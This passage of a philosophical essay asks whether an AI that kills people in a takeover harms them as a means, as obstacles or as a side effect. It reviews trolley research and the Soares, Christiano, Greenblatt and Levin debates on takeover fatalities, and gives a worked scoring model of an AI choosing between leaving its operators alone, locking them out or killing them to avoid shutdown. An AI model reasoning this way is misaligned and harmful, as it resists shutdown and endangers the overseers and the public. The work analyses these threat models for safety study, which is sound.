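The operators about to press the switch most resemble direct threats, but only in the structure of the case. Frowe and Quong discuss people defending their own lives. Quong justifies self-defence partly on the grounds that people may give extra weight to their own interests, and partly on the grounds that those who threaten unjust harm can lose their protection against being harmed. We can't assume that an AI has a life of this kind to defend, and its operators threaten no unjust harm. The AI's act may therefore be eliminative without having any of the permissions that Frowe and Quong attach to eliminating a threat.

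People who might one day press the switch or build a rival are a much larger group, which could include almost everyone. An AI that killed them as a precaution would also be acting eliminatively, but Frowe's categories fit them poorly. A chemist who would never have gone near the AI, for example, does not endanger its project, so she is not a threat to it. Harming her does not protect the project either, so she is not a bystander in Frowe's sense. Her death is eliminative because of the AI's reason for killing her, not because of anything she did or would have done.

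People who merely live nearby are moral obstacles only to an agent that sees their presence as a reason to hold back. An AI that gave their lives no weight would not regard them as obstacles, and would kill them as a side effect. If the same AI had a strict rule against killing, it would have a reason to move them away first, perhaps by force. That harm would be eliminative and, on this view, harder to justify than an equal harm caused as a side effect. But it would be much smaller than the original harm, because the residents would lose their homes rather than their lives. So a plan does not always become worse when its harm changes from a side effect to an intended means.

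### Does the difference carry moral weight?

Frowe says that exploitative killing is especially wrong because it shows an abhorrent attitude, that of regarding an innocent person as a tool. McMahan replies that a person could have this attitude and never act on it, and that the main objection is to actually using someone. He adds, following Derek Parfit, that even an exploitative killer need not treat the victim merely as a means. Someone who kills one person to save many might refuse to do it to save only a few, and might make a large sacrifice to spare the victim pain. An AI that kills its operators because they are in its way, giving their lives no weight, has far less regard for them than this killer has for the victim, even though it does not use them.

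Frowe uses the division to argue that we may kill an innocent person who threatens us, even to save a single life. In her main example, the wind blows a woman down a well towards a man trapped at the bottom, who can survive only by vaporising her with a ray gun. Frowe thinks this is easier to justify than killing a bystander because it is eliminative. She adds that people have an especially strong duty not to kill others with their own bodies, and that others may enforce this duty. She concludes that the falling woman must bear most of the harm of being killed, and that the rest of that harm is a lesser evil than the man's death.

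McMahan thinks Frowe's argument fails because the woman has no control over her fall, so she can't have a duty not to land on anyone. He also finds it hard to believe that a passing stranger would be morally required to vaporise her, as the argument seems to imply. His own argument starts from Obstructor, where it seems wrong to shoot Shield to save only one person. Vaporising the falling woman is also an eliminative killing of someone not responsible for the danger, so it is normally wrong too, unless the two cases differ in some other relevant way. If he is right, the fact that a killing is eliminative is not enough to justify it even when a human life is at stake, so it could hardly justify killing people to protect an AI's project.

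He also has an argument about timing. Suppose the woman has already landed, unhurt, and has fatally damaged one of the man's organs. A surgeon could save him by taking hers, which would kill her. This would be exploitative, whereas killing her just before she landed would have been eliminative. Most people probably think the timing makes a moral difference. McMahan doubts that we can defend this, because in both cases someone kills her to stop her from causing the man's death. He thinks both killings are wrong, but that if a would-be murderer had caused the same damage by driving a car at the man, it would be permissible to kill the driver either before the impact or afterwards for his organ.

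A more thorough sceptic could say that we have no reason to think exploitative killings are generally worse than eliminative ones. On this view, the familiar examples are misleading because they also differ in other ways, such as whether the victim posed a threat. If we compare using a threatening person with removing the same person, we may react the same way to both.

McMahan describes another case in which it is hard even to tell whether a killing is exploitative or eliminative. A villain orders a man, at gunpoint, to kill an unconscious woman. Killing her looks exploitative, because the man seems to need a victim to obey. But if she vanished, the villain would have no reason to threaten him, so he would be better off without her. The killing therefore seems eliminative, yet most people think it would be wrong.

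These arguments suggest that the division matters less than whether the victim was responsible for a threat and how much was at stake. They do not show that it never matters, and McMahan accepts that the killing in Literal Shield is worse than the one in Obstructor. The division is more useful for describing a plan than for excusing one. For example, it separates an AI that exploits people, and so has a reason to keep them around, from one that eliminates them and has no such reason.

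### How people judge obstacle cases

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), the psychologists Greene, Cushman and colleagues tested something very close to the bridge case. They told 366 people about a man called Joe, who could save five workmen from a trolley through an action that would kill one man. Each person read one of four versions and rated, on a nine-point scale, how morally acceptable Joe's action was.

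In the two obstacle versions, Joe has to cross a high, narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and the man is in his way. In "obstacle push" he pushes the man off to get past. In "obstacle collide" he runs for the switch and knocks the man off as a side effect. In the other two versions, the trolley goes round a loop of side track that leads back to the five. The man's body stops the trolley in "loop", whereas a heavy weight behind him stops it in "loop weight". Loop weight has the same structure as Shield in Front, because the trolley hits the man on its way to the weight.

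People gave obstacle push a mean rating of 4.98, obstacle collide 6.25, and both loop cases about 5.9. They therefore distinguished removing an obstacle from knocking someone down on the way past. But they did not always rate exploitation lower than elimination, since they found it more acceptable to use the man on the loop than to push the man on the footbridge.

Greene and colleagues attribute this to personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. In their other experiments, participants rated pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley at about 4, whether by hand or with a pole, and dropping him through a trapdoor at about 5. They conclude that people object most strongly when an agent harms someone both as a means and with personal force.

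Quinn's division may explain part of what remains. Obstacle push scored about a point higher than pushing a man into the trolley's path, although both involve an intended push. Greene and colleagues suggest that this is because Joe doesn't use the man who is merely in his way. The two cases come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), an introduction to a reprint of the study, Greene lists this gap among the results that personal force and intention cannot explain.

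Their speedboat experiment suggests that people take eliminative harm seriously. Five swimmers are drowning, and the only way to reach them in time is to lighten the boat by removing a passenger who cannot swim. The passenger's weight is the obstacle, so this is a case of elimination, although the study did not present it as one. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "permissible", pushing the passenger out by hand scored 2.28, and accelerating so that the passenger fell off the back scored 3.3.

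Later work supports some of this. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 27,502 people in 45 countries, with an effect of personal force in the Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries. The evidence that personal force and intention interact was very strong in the West, fell short of the study's threshold in the South, and was inconclusive in the East. These main analyses excluded 81% of participants, many because they already knew the trolley problem. With everyone included, the Eastern group also showed the interaction on trolley cases, but not on speedboat cases. The test of the interaction was not an exact repeat of the obstacle experiment because it used partly different dilemmas.

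Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. They found a small overall tendency for people to judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, and it depended mainly on whether the agent made personal contact with the victim. Results without contact vary widely. In two of the studies they list, fewer people approved of the loop case than of the matching side-effect case (48% against 62% in one study, and 56% against 72% in the other). In two others, approval was the same for both cases, at 89% in one study and 77% in the other.

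An AI that cuts a power line or changes a password uses no personal force against anyone. People's intuitions about means and side effects are weakest in cases like these, so the public may see little difference between an AI that kills its operators to stop them and one that kills hospital patients because the hospital happens to be on the same power line. The two could still differ morally, since few people would defend the principle that personal force makes a moral difference.

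### Which version of double effect fits the data?

Simon Fitzpatrick bases his case for a Quinn-style account largely on an experiment by Waldmann and Dieterich. A trolley is about to hit a bus carrying ten people, and someone can divert it towards a bus carrying two. In one version the side track loops back, so the bus carrying two has to stop the trolley for the ten to be saved. Participants generally approved of diverting the trolley in both versions, with no significant difference between them.

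William FitzPatrick's account of closeness seems to predict that people would object to the loop, because the trolley hitting an occupied bus constitutes harm to the people inside. So does Lawrence Masek's account, which holds that agents intend every effect they believe lies on the causal path to their end. Quinn's version predicts what participants actually said, because an empty bus would have stopped the trolley just as well, so the two passengers were not involved as a means.

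Other results fit less well. Waldmann and Wiegmann described a train that workers could stop only by ramming it so that a passenger was thrown against the brake lever and killed. Participants rated this highly too, although the plan depended on the passenger's body. When Liao and colleagues made it very clear that only the man on the loop could stop the trolley, people were still inclined to permit turning it. Simon Fitzpatrick accepts that the evidence does not decide between his hypothesis and a rival from Waldmann's group, that people focus on whatever the agent acts on and pay less attention to the other victims. Quinn's version therefore does better than the two alternatives he considers, but it is far from established.

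The obstacle experiment also helps show what form a Quinn-style account would have to take. People judged obstacle push more harshly than obstacle collide, even though an empty footbridge would have suited Joe best. If they had asked only whether his plan would have worked without the man, they should have treated obstacle push like a side effect. They seem to care whether Joe has to do something to the man who is actually there, as the AI has to do something to its operators.

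### The Knobe effect and the labelling of AI harms

In all these experiments, people judged whether an action was acceptable. Their moral views would also influence their answers if they were asked directly what the agent intended, as Joshua Knobe's work shows. In his best-known example, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. But if the programme will help the environment instead, and he is equally indifferent, most people say he did not help it intentionally.

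Researchers debate how real this effect is and what causes it. Simon Fitzpatrick suggests that what people say about intention may come from different mental processes than their moral judgments do. The effect does not seem to explain why trolley studies often find so little difference between means and side effects. Feltz and May point out that if people were treating bad side effects as intended, they should condemn both kinds of case, but in some of these studies they approve of both. Some studies also find that people call side effects less intentional than means in trolley cases.

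An AI that kills people for a project of its own is more like the chairman than like someone trying to save five workmen, so the Knobe effect could easily distort reports about it. Suppose reviewers have to label the hospital deaths in Shared supply as intentional or unintentional. Those most appalled by the AI's indifference will be the most likely to choose "intentional", even though the deaths did nothing for its plan. Reviewers who sympathised with the project might make the opposite mistake and label the operators' deaths in Killing to disable "unintentional". It would be safer to ask reviewers whether the AI would have acted the same way if the victims had been elsewhere and, as Foot asks, whether it would have tried again if they had survived. Moral disapproval could still influence the answers, but reviewers could check them against what the AI did and any record of its plan.

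## Whether an AI's plan would need people dead or only unable to interfere

In the operators case, an AI could stop people in several ways, but the case doesn't show which one a real system would choose. Two AIs with the same goal might act differently because only one of them can change the locks. Whether an AI would use people's deaths as a means therefore depends on what else it could do, the drawbacks of each option, and how much it would give up to spare a life.

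*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that a misaligned superhuman AI would have a good instrumental reason to disempower humanity, and so would do it. This basic argument for expecting an AI to take over involves no killing, so it takes a further argument to show that people would die.

An AI's intent matters a good deal to what might prevent deaths, though not to how many people die. An AI that kills people as a by-product might stop for a very small reason, while one that kills them in order to win would need a large reason or another way to win. *Book Review* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, however, cautions against dwelling on whether an AI "tries to kill us", arguing that death would be a side effect and that intent is "largely irrelevant".

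### Soares's two reasons

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI that cared nothing for people would destroy them, partly because they live among resources it could use. He recalls, from a calculation he had not redone for years, that burning the living matter in a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That energy would let the AI start sooner, so its probes would reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

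The Sun and the asteroids offer far more resources than human bodies do, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI doesn't need to choose, since it can harvest both. It could also kill people without touching their bodies. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze.

These two uses of resources harm people in different ways. The people who freeze are like the residents in Expansion, because the AI would have built the same collectors around the Sun if the Earth had been empty. But an AI that broke people down for their matter would be using them, even if any other matter would have worked as well, so those deaths would be exploitative rather than a by-product. Critch and Tsimerman sort their scenarios in much the same way. They class the farmland story, in which people starve, as unintentional, but they class it as intentional killing when AIs harvest the living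 world, "including humans", for fuel and building materials.

Soares's other reason is that people might build a rival superintelligence, so the AI would have to deal with people in particular. But it could prevent a rival by watching everyone and stepping in when necessary. Soares considers this in a footnote and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He thinks killing people would be much easier, because the monitoring would have to detect every attempt while clever people tried to subvert it.

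Soares claims that killing people would take less effort than keeping them under lasting surveillance, but he doesn't estimate the effort for either. If he is right, the result is Killing to disable on the scale of the whole species. If lasting surveillance turned out to be easy, an AI with the same goal would have much less reason to kill anyone.

### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments that surveillance would take few resources for a powerful AI. He thinks a takeover would have about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, whereas a figure nearer 99% would fit Soares's argument, and he wanted Soares to give numbers. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its growth by closer to a month than a year.

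He makes a similar point about conflict. Killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to prevail, especially if the AI is weak. For a very powerful AI, he thinks, the advantage would be negligible. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. Another commenter added that guarding each person with several superintelligences would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

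Christiano still expects many deaths, but for different reasons. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between AIs, in which a lead of a few days, or resources taken from people, could decide the winner. Weak AIs might also kill many people while taking over, either to carry out threats or because they had no other sure way to make people harmless. Or an AI might want something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI simply not caring about people and killing them for their resources.

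Killing people to carry out a threat is exploitative, while killing them because nothing else would make them harmless is eliminative. Christiano expects both mainly from AIs that are not yet secure.

Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because a single AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. He also said that his post was about an AI utterly indifferent to people, and that whether a real one would care slightly was a separate question. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Christiano doesn't deny that a completely indifferent AI might kill everyone for a trivial gain. He argues that we can't be confident of complete indifference, and almost any preference about people could outweigh a gain that small.

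Christiano's argument about surveillance seems stronger than Soares's. An AI able to take eight billion people apart while they resisted could probably also watch them. Soares could answer that killing people ends the threat permanently, whereas guarding them has to succeed every year for as long as the AI's project lasts. That difference matters only if each year of guarding carries a noticeable risk. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* supports Christiano on the resources needed, since an AI with a large enough advantage could keep humanity safe and harmless with only a fraction of whatever it allotted to humanity. But this depends on the AI caring enough about people not to let them die out.

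### Why cheap may not be cheap enough

Yudkowsky and Soares still hold this view. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against letting unlikely survival scenarios distract from the main scenario, in which people die because the AI is using up the planet. But *The Problem* (2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, still includes the threat of a rival AI among its three routes to extinction. An AI could take the air, sunlight and food that people depend on, or even their bodies. It could eliminate people because they might build a competitor. Or it could build so much, so fast, that waste heat and pollution made the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

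MIRI adds that the waste heat would kill people even if the AI were too powerful to regard them as a threat. So even if, as Christiano observes, a strong AI has little to fear, people would not be safe. They would die as a side effect of the AI's activity instead of being killed deliberately.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the book's supplement, accepts much of the arithmetic behind the claim that sparing people would take little energy. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and keeping eight billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, which is very little for something that can harvest stars. But the AI would have to leave a gap in its solar collectors that moved with the Earth, and aim their waste heat elsewhere. Most people could easily feed the nearest anthill but don't, and the AI would likewise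 spare people only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with the energy.

An AI trained on human writing might pick up some small concern for us, but in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help, because there are many ways to care a little and few of them are what we would want. An AI might keep people but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might edit out its parasites. Or it might grant everyone's wishes, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. These are good reasons to doubt that we would enjoy the result but weaker reasons to expect that everyone would be dead, since in several of their examples people survive under an AI's control.

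### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He counts it as a takeover only if the AIs have seized effectively all power, no group of people controls them, and they did not get the power through deals they went on to honour. If that happens, he expects about 50% of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

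He also uses "death" broadly. It includes changing people without their informed consent so drastically that they become someone else, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI, and copying their minds into a computer if they would object on reflection. So some ways of making people unable to interfere count as killing them even if their bodies stay alive. His extinction figure covers deaths within 300 years of the takeover.

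He separates three causes:

| Cause | Many people die | Everyone dies | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 25% likely | About 15% likely | About 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already caused extinction | No separate figure | About 5% likely | About 25% |
| An active wish to kill people or change them drastically | About 8% likely | About 4% likely | No separate figure |

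He combines them to get a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the total expected share of people who die to about half.

More than half of the extinction risk in these figures comes from expansion, where the deaths look like by-products. But the three causes don't correspond exactly to side effects, means and ends. Greenblatt's description of expansion includes killing people who "mildly get in the way", which is elimination. The takeover deaths include those from failed attempts by other AIs, which might kill people they weren't aimed at. So we can't tell from his table what share of the deaths an AI would intend.

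The estimate for expansion depends mostly on whether the AI has some small motive to keep people alive. The motive might be the AI's own preference, or it might come from someone else, such as an alien civilisation that would reward the AI for preserving humanity. Greenblatt thinks a small motive is about 85% likely, with about a 20% chance that it would not be enough to keep people alive. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He then adjusts for the possibility that the AI cares a great deal about keeping people alive, or doesn't want to expand quickly.

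A reader who accepted the general approach put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. If we keep Greenblatt's 20% chance that a small motive would fail, the chance that one exists and works falls from about 70% to at most 12%. Neither figure rests on much evidence, and the estimate for expansion depends heavily on which one is used.

### What a tiny concern would prevent

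Greenblatt claims that keeping people alive during an industrial expansion would probably delay it by less than a month. The delay would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. An AI that cared enough about human survival to give up a billionth of its resources would therefore keep people alive. It might still boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, since saving the Earth itself would take more resources.

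An AI could give up far more by sparing people during a takeover than by sparing them during its expansion. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 90% chance of success if it spares people and a 95% chance if it kills them. By sparing them, it gives up 5% of everything it hopes to gain, which is fifty million times the billionth it would give up by sparing them during expansion. A concern for people strong enough to save them from expansion would have almost no effect here. To spare them, the AI would need to count human survival among its main priorities, or have a rule against killing that it did not weigh against success.

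A tiny concern for people wouldn't help against an active wish to kill either, because the wish would outweigh it. It could also fail during an expansion. An impatient AI might see a month's delay as a large loss. If several AIs were racing one another and couldn't agree to slow down, the first to spare people might lose a large share of the resources to the others. An AI might also intend to look after us but never do it, as organisations often neglect tasks that take little effort but are nobody's priority.

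Readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed whether slight concern works in this way. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy. One commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly prefers a living humanity to a dead one might still prefer an extra galaxy to keeping humanity alive.

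Greenblatt replied that this is a slight preference, and that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a small share of one's resources. He thinks such caring is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter agreed that people are like this but doubted that AIs trained by reward would be. Whether an AI's expansion kills people seems to depend mainly on this point. If its concern for people grows with its wealth, saving them would take only a small share of its resources, but if its concern is a fixed amount, the growing value of everything else will eventually exceed it.

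### When people fight back

So far the people in Expansion have died without affecting the AI's plans. John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that this is unlikely, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would set out to exterminate them to end the threat. For billions of people to die only as a by-product, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also need an oddly balanced preference against killing, strong enough for it to choose a nonlethal takeover that probably required more resources, but too weak to stop it killing billions afterwards.

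Levin therefore expects either few people to die or nearly everyone. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit the harm while they work, but deaths rise steeply once they fail. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a small remnant kept like animals in a zoo, an 8% chance that an AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include the possibility that no takeover happens. If one does, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

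The analogy with airliners is weak, because everyone on board suffers the same impact at the same moment, whereas an expansion might take months and reach some regions long before others. The argument about resistance is better. Resistance changes the kind of harm as well as the number of deaths. Once the residents in Expansion start wrecking the AI's machines, the AI has a reason to act against them that it would not have had on empty land. Its ultimate goal is the same, but the harm to the residents is now elimination rather than a side effect.

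If the AI kills only the people who fight and the heat kills the rest, only the first deaths are eliminative, and the deaths from heat remain by-products. If it kills the whole population because it can't tell who will fight next, or doesn't care to find out, all of the deaths are eliminative. When an intention to kill some people results in the deaths of almost everyone, Critch and Tsimerman call the whole event intentional, as the law does when a murderer also kills bystanders. This makes sense if the AI aims a weapon at soldiers and it spreads to everybody else, but less sense if the heat would have killed the others anyway.

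An AI has a reason to kill people for resisting only if their resistance can do some damage. Soares expects an AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he could accept Levin's condition of near-instant disempowerment and still predict deaths by heat. Levin gives less weight to the possibility that the AI could leave people enough room to live. They would then resist less, because they resist when its expansion is going to kill them. For an AI that could still lose a fight, this restraint might take fewer resources than either war or surveillance.

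### What killing would cost the AI

An AI that kills people also loses whatever they were doing for it. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. Greenblatt adds that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies during a transition.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) centers on this kind of dependence. It looks for conditions under which a misaligned and vastly stronger AI would still not ruin humanity, and it weakens humanity's position in stages. At first, people can punish the AI. Then they can't, but rival AIs compete for what people produce. Next there is only one AI, and in the worst case it has no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI with such a stake would lose something by killing the people who produce what it wants.

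MIRI thinks this protection would not last. The strong stop trading with the weak when they can gain more by overpowering them. People stopped keeping most of their horses once they had cars, and if AIs could do all human work better, people would have nothing to sell. So weak AIs have the strongest military reason to kill people, but they also depend on people most. A strong AI would lose little by killing people and, if Christiano is right, would also gain little.

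Existing systems may not have reached even the weak end of this range. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as described in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios writes that they would have to be much better at several things, including planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

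### An example with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Ten operators are about to decide whether to switch an AI off, and there is a 50% chance they will. The AI's project is worth 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if they stop it. The AI can leave the operators alone, lock them out or kill them.

Each option has a score:

score = 100 × (1 − chance of being stopped) − cost − (weight on a life × deaths)

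The chance of being stopped covers everything that might go wrong, including discovery, retaliation and operators regaining access. The cost covers effort, guarding and the loss of the operators' help. The weight is the number of points the AI would give up to save one life.

| Option | Chance of being stopped | Cost | Deaths | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
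| Leave them alone | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lock them out | 15% | 5 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Kill them | 10% | 2 | 10 | 88 | 78 | 48 |

If the AI gives no weight to the operators' lives, it kills them. Killing them scores 8 points higher than locking them out, 5 because it is less likely to fail and 3 because it takes fewer resources. With ten lives at stake, that advantage is 0.8 points per life, so the AI locks the operators out instead if it gives each life a weight above 0.8. It still takes control away from them, because it gives weight to their lives but not to their authority.

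Now suppose the AI can't lock them out. At a weight of 1, killing them scores 78 and leaving them alone scores 50, so it kills them. It would leave them alone and accept the risk of shutdown only if the weight were above 3.8. An AI with a weight of 2 would therefore spare its operators if it could lock them out and kill them if it couldn't. A nonlethal option that works well enough can save lives without changing the AI's values.

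With these numbers, locking the operators out is worthwhile to the AI only if the chance of shutdown is above 20%. For an AI that gives lives no weight, killing them is worthwhile if the chance is above 12%. At 15%, such an AI would kill the operators if it could, but would not bother to lock them out. If it gave lives a weight of 1, it would leave them alone.

The comparison changes if the AI is much stronger. Say it has only a 1% chance of being stopped whichever method it uses, and killing takes 0.1 points off its score while a lock-out takes off 0.2. Killing then scores only 0.1 points higher, or 0.01 points per life, so the AI needs only one-eightieth as much concern for the operators' lives as before to choose the lock-out. If the AI is so strong that people would have only a 0.5% chance of stopping it, leaving them alone scores 99.5, which is better than either way of removing them.

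But this AI might still want the land that ten residents live on, and they might fight. If the chance that they stop the AI rises from 0.5% to 5% when it builds there, ignoring them scores only 95. Killing them scores 98.9 if the AI gives their lives no weight, so an AI that started out indifferent to them would end up killing them, as Levin predicts. However, if the AI could avoid the fight by building elsewhere and lose less than 0.6 points, it would do so even without caring about the residents.

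The length of the project matters as much as the AI's strength. Suppose a project is worth 100 points to an AI, and the only alternative to killing its ten operators is to hold them somewhere, with a 1% chance each year that they get free and stop the project. Over one year, that risk lowers the project's expected value by 1 point. Over fifty years, the chance that they get free at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, which lowers the expected value by about 39 points if the project produces its value only at the end. If the two methods are otherwise equal, an AI with a one-year project will spare the operators if it values each life at just over 0.1 points, but an AI with a fifty-year project must value each life at nearly 4 points to spare them.

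This is the best case for Soares's claim that killing is easier than surveillance, but it has two limits. Some nonlethal methods, such as moving to computers that nobody can reach, don't need constant renewal. And killing ten operators doesn't stop interference permanently, because their employer can hire ten more. An AI that needed to be safe from interference forever would have to deal with everyone who might ever build a rival or find its off switch. It would need either permanent control over all of humanity or everyone dead, and people under permanent control would still be alive.

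The calculation assumes an AI that compares its options and picks the best. Levin doubts that a real one would be so orderly, since models that defy people today often seem to have lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. If an AI does reason this way, it is most likely to choose killing when it is strong enough to attempt a takeover but not strong enough to hold people safely, when it needs them out of the way for a long time, and when sparing them would noticeably reduce its chance of success. A much stronger AI would have less need to kill anyone deliberately. People's survival would then depend on whether it cared enough to make a very small sacrifice to keep them alive.

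## Whether an AI's plan can be read finely enough to tell

Two AIs could kill the same people for the same project and differ only in which effect their plans relied on. One needs its operators dead because nothing else would stop them from shutting it off. The other only needs them disabled, but uses a method that also kills them. Telling the two apart requires finding out which effect each plan relied on, which assumes there is a fact about that.

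### Is there always a fact about what an agent intends?

The philosopher Timothy Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, argues against the idea that an intention is a speech people make to themselves before they act. Pascal mocked that idea in the seventeenth century by quoting an authority who let a gentleman answer a challenge to a duel, as long as he went to the field meaning to take a walk and to defend himself if attacked. In Chappell's view, shared conventions about actions fix what we intend, much as a language fixes what our words mean, so someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head intends to kill, whatever they tell themselves.

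An effect can be certain without being intended. Chappell went for a bike ride knowing, but not intending, that it would slightly change the regional health statistics. One aim of the ride was to set a personal best, though that was unlikely. Chappell also meant the ride to provide exercise, fresh air and a test of a new bike. Since one act can be done with several intentions, showing that an AI intended to disable its operators doesn't rule out that it also intended to kill them.

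However, conventions are incomplete and may not settle every case. Chappell replies that in hard cases what we intend may also be "incompletely determinate", and a vague standard would then be appropriate. Chappell does not claim that most intentions are indeterminate.

This concession is bigger for AI than for people. Chappell follows Wittgenstein in basing these conventions on a way of acting that human beings share, and adds that we could not understand a talking lion because lions do not share it. If an AI shot its operators, our conventions would still apply well enough, and most observers would say that it intended to kill them. But if it used a new method that disabled people on Monday and killed them on Thursday, our conventions might not settle whether it intended the deaths. If conventions are all that fix intentions, there would then be no fact about whether it did.

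The best reply starts from a test that Chappell also uses. If a trolley on the looping track misses the man whose body was going to stop it, the person who diverted it will think "My plan has misfired". If it misses a man on an ordinary side track, that person will be relieved. What counts as a failure to an agent depends on the agent, not on how observers describe the act. Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends the doctrine with a similar account. She takes it from Michael Bratman, who, much like Cavanaugh, explains intentions by how they guide an agent's planning. Two effects could therefore always occur together and still play different parts in the plan.

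This reply works only if the agent would respond in some definite way when one effect occurred without the other. An AI that had never represented its operators as alive but unable to act might have no settled response to that situation, and might respond differently depending on how it was described. In that case there would be no finer distinction to discover, and we should say so instead of labeling the harm as intended or a side effect. But we can't know this without examining the AI, which is in one respect easier than examining a person, because experimenters can put copies of the same system into many slightly different situations.

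### Definitions of intention for machines

Computer scientists have tried to define intention exactly enough to apply it to such systems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. The agent has a utility function and assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed whatever it did.

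Suppose the agent performs action a, and let REF(a) be a set of other actions to compare it with. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O if O belongs to some set O′ (possibly O itself) that meets two conditions:

1. Sufficiency: expected utility of a ≤ the highest expected utility of any action in REF(a), when the variables in O′ keep the values that a would have given them.
2. Minimality: no smaller part of O′ meets the first condition.

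The larger set O′ accounts for agents who have several reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. If he wants both of them dead, he might plant it even if one of them were certain to die anyway, so the test has to hold both deaths fixed together. If he wants only Rufus dead, the requirement that the set be minimal prevents Sibella's death from counting as intended just because it was added to the set.

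Under a second definition, an agent intends a particular outcome (a value of a variable) if it intends to affect that variable, thinks the value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of the earlier definition but corrects a fault. An algorithm that recommends videos might earn its reward when people watch. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best result although it did nothing to cause this. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends this result. The paper defines intention directly for outcomes. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make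 that other action just as good. The paper also applies minimality to the circumstances in which the agent intends the outcome, which excludes cases where the outcome would have happened regardless.

They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. If someone burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys his neighbour's car, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because its destruction doesn't help him get the money. A robot that fetches coffee does intend to resist being switched off, because it has to stay on to fetch the coffee.

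### The operators case as a causal model

The first two versions of the operators case need only four variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the AI acts against the operators, instead of leaving them alone.
- D: the operators are dead.
- N: the operators are unable to act.
- G: the AI achieves its goal.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, the act subtracts 1 point, and the AI gives the operators' lives no weight. The AI scores 99 if it acts and 0 if it leaves the operators alone, because they then switch it off.

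In "Killing to disable", the natural model is a chain in which the act (A) causes death (D), death causes inability (N), and inability secures the goal (G), so D = A, N = D and G = N.

1. Hold nothing fixed. Leaving the operators alone scores 0, which is less than 99, so the AI has a reason to act.
2. Hold D at 1 while the AI leaves them alone. They are now dead without its help, so they can't act and the goal is achieved. This scores 100, which is more than 99, so D meets the first condition.
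3. Look for a smaller set. The only one is the empty set, which failed in step 1. D therefore meets the minimality condition, and the AI intends to affect whether the operators die.
4. Look at the possible values. Death is the only result the AI expects from its act, so it intends their deaths.

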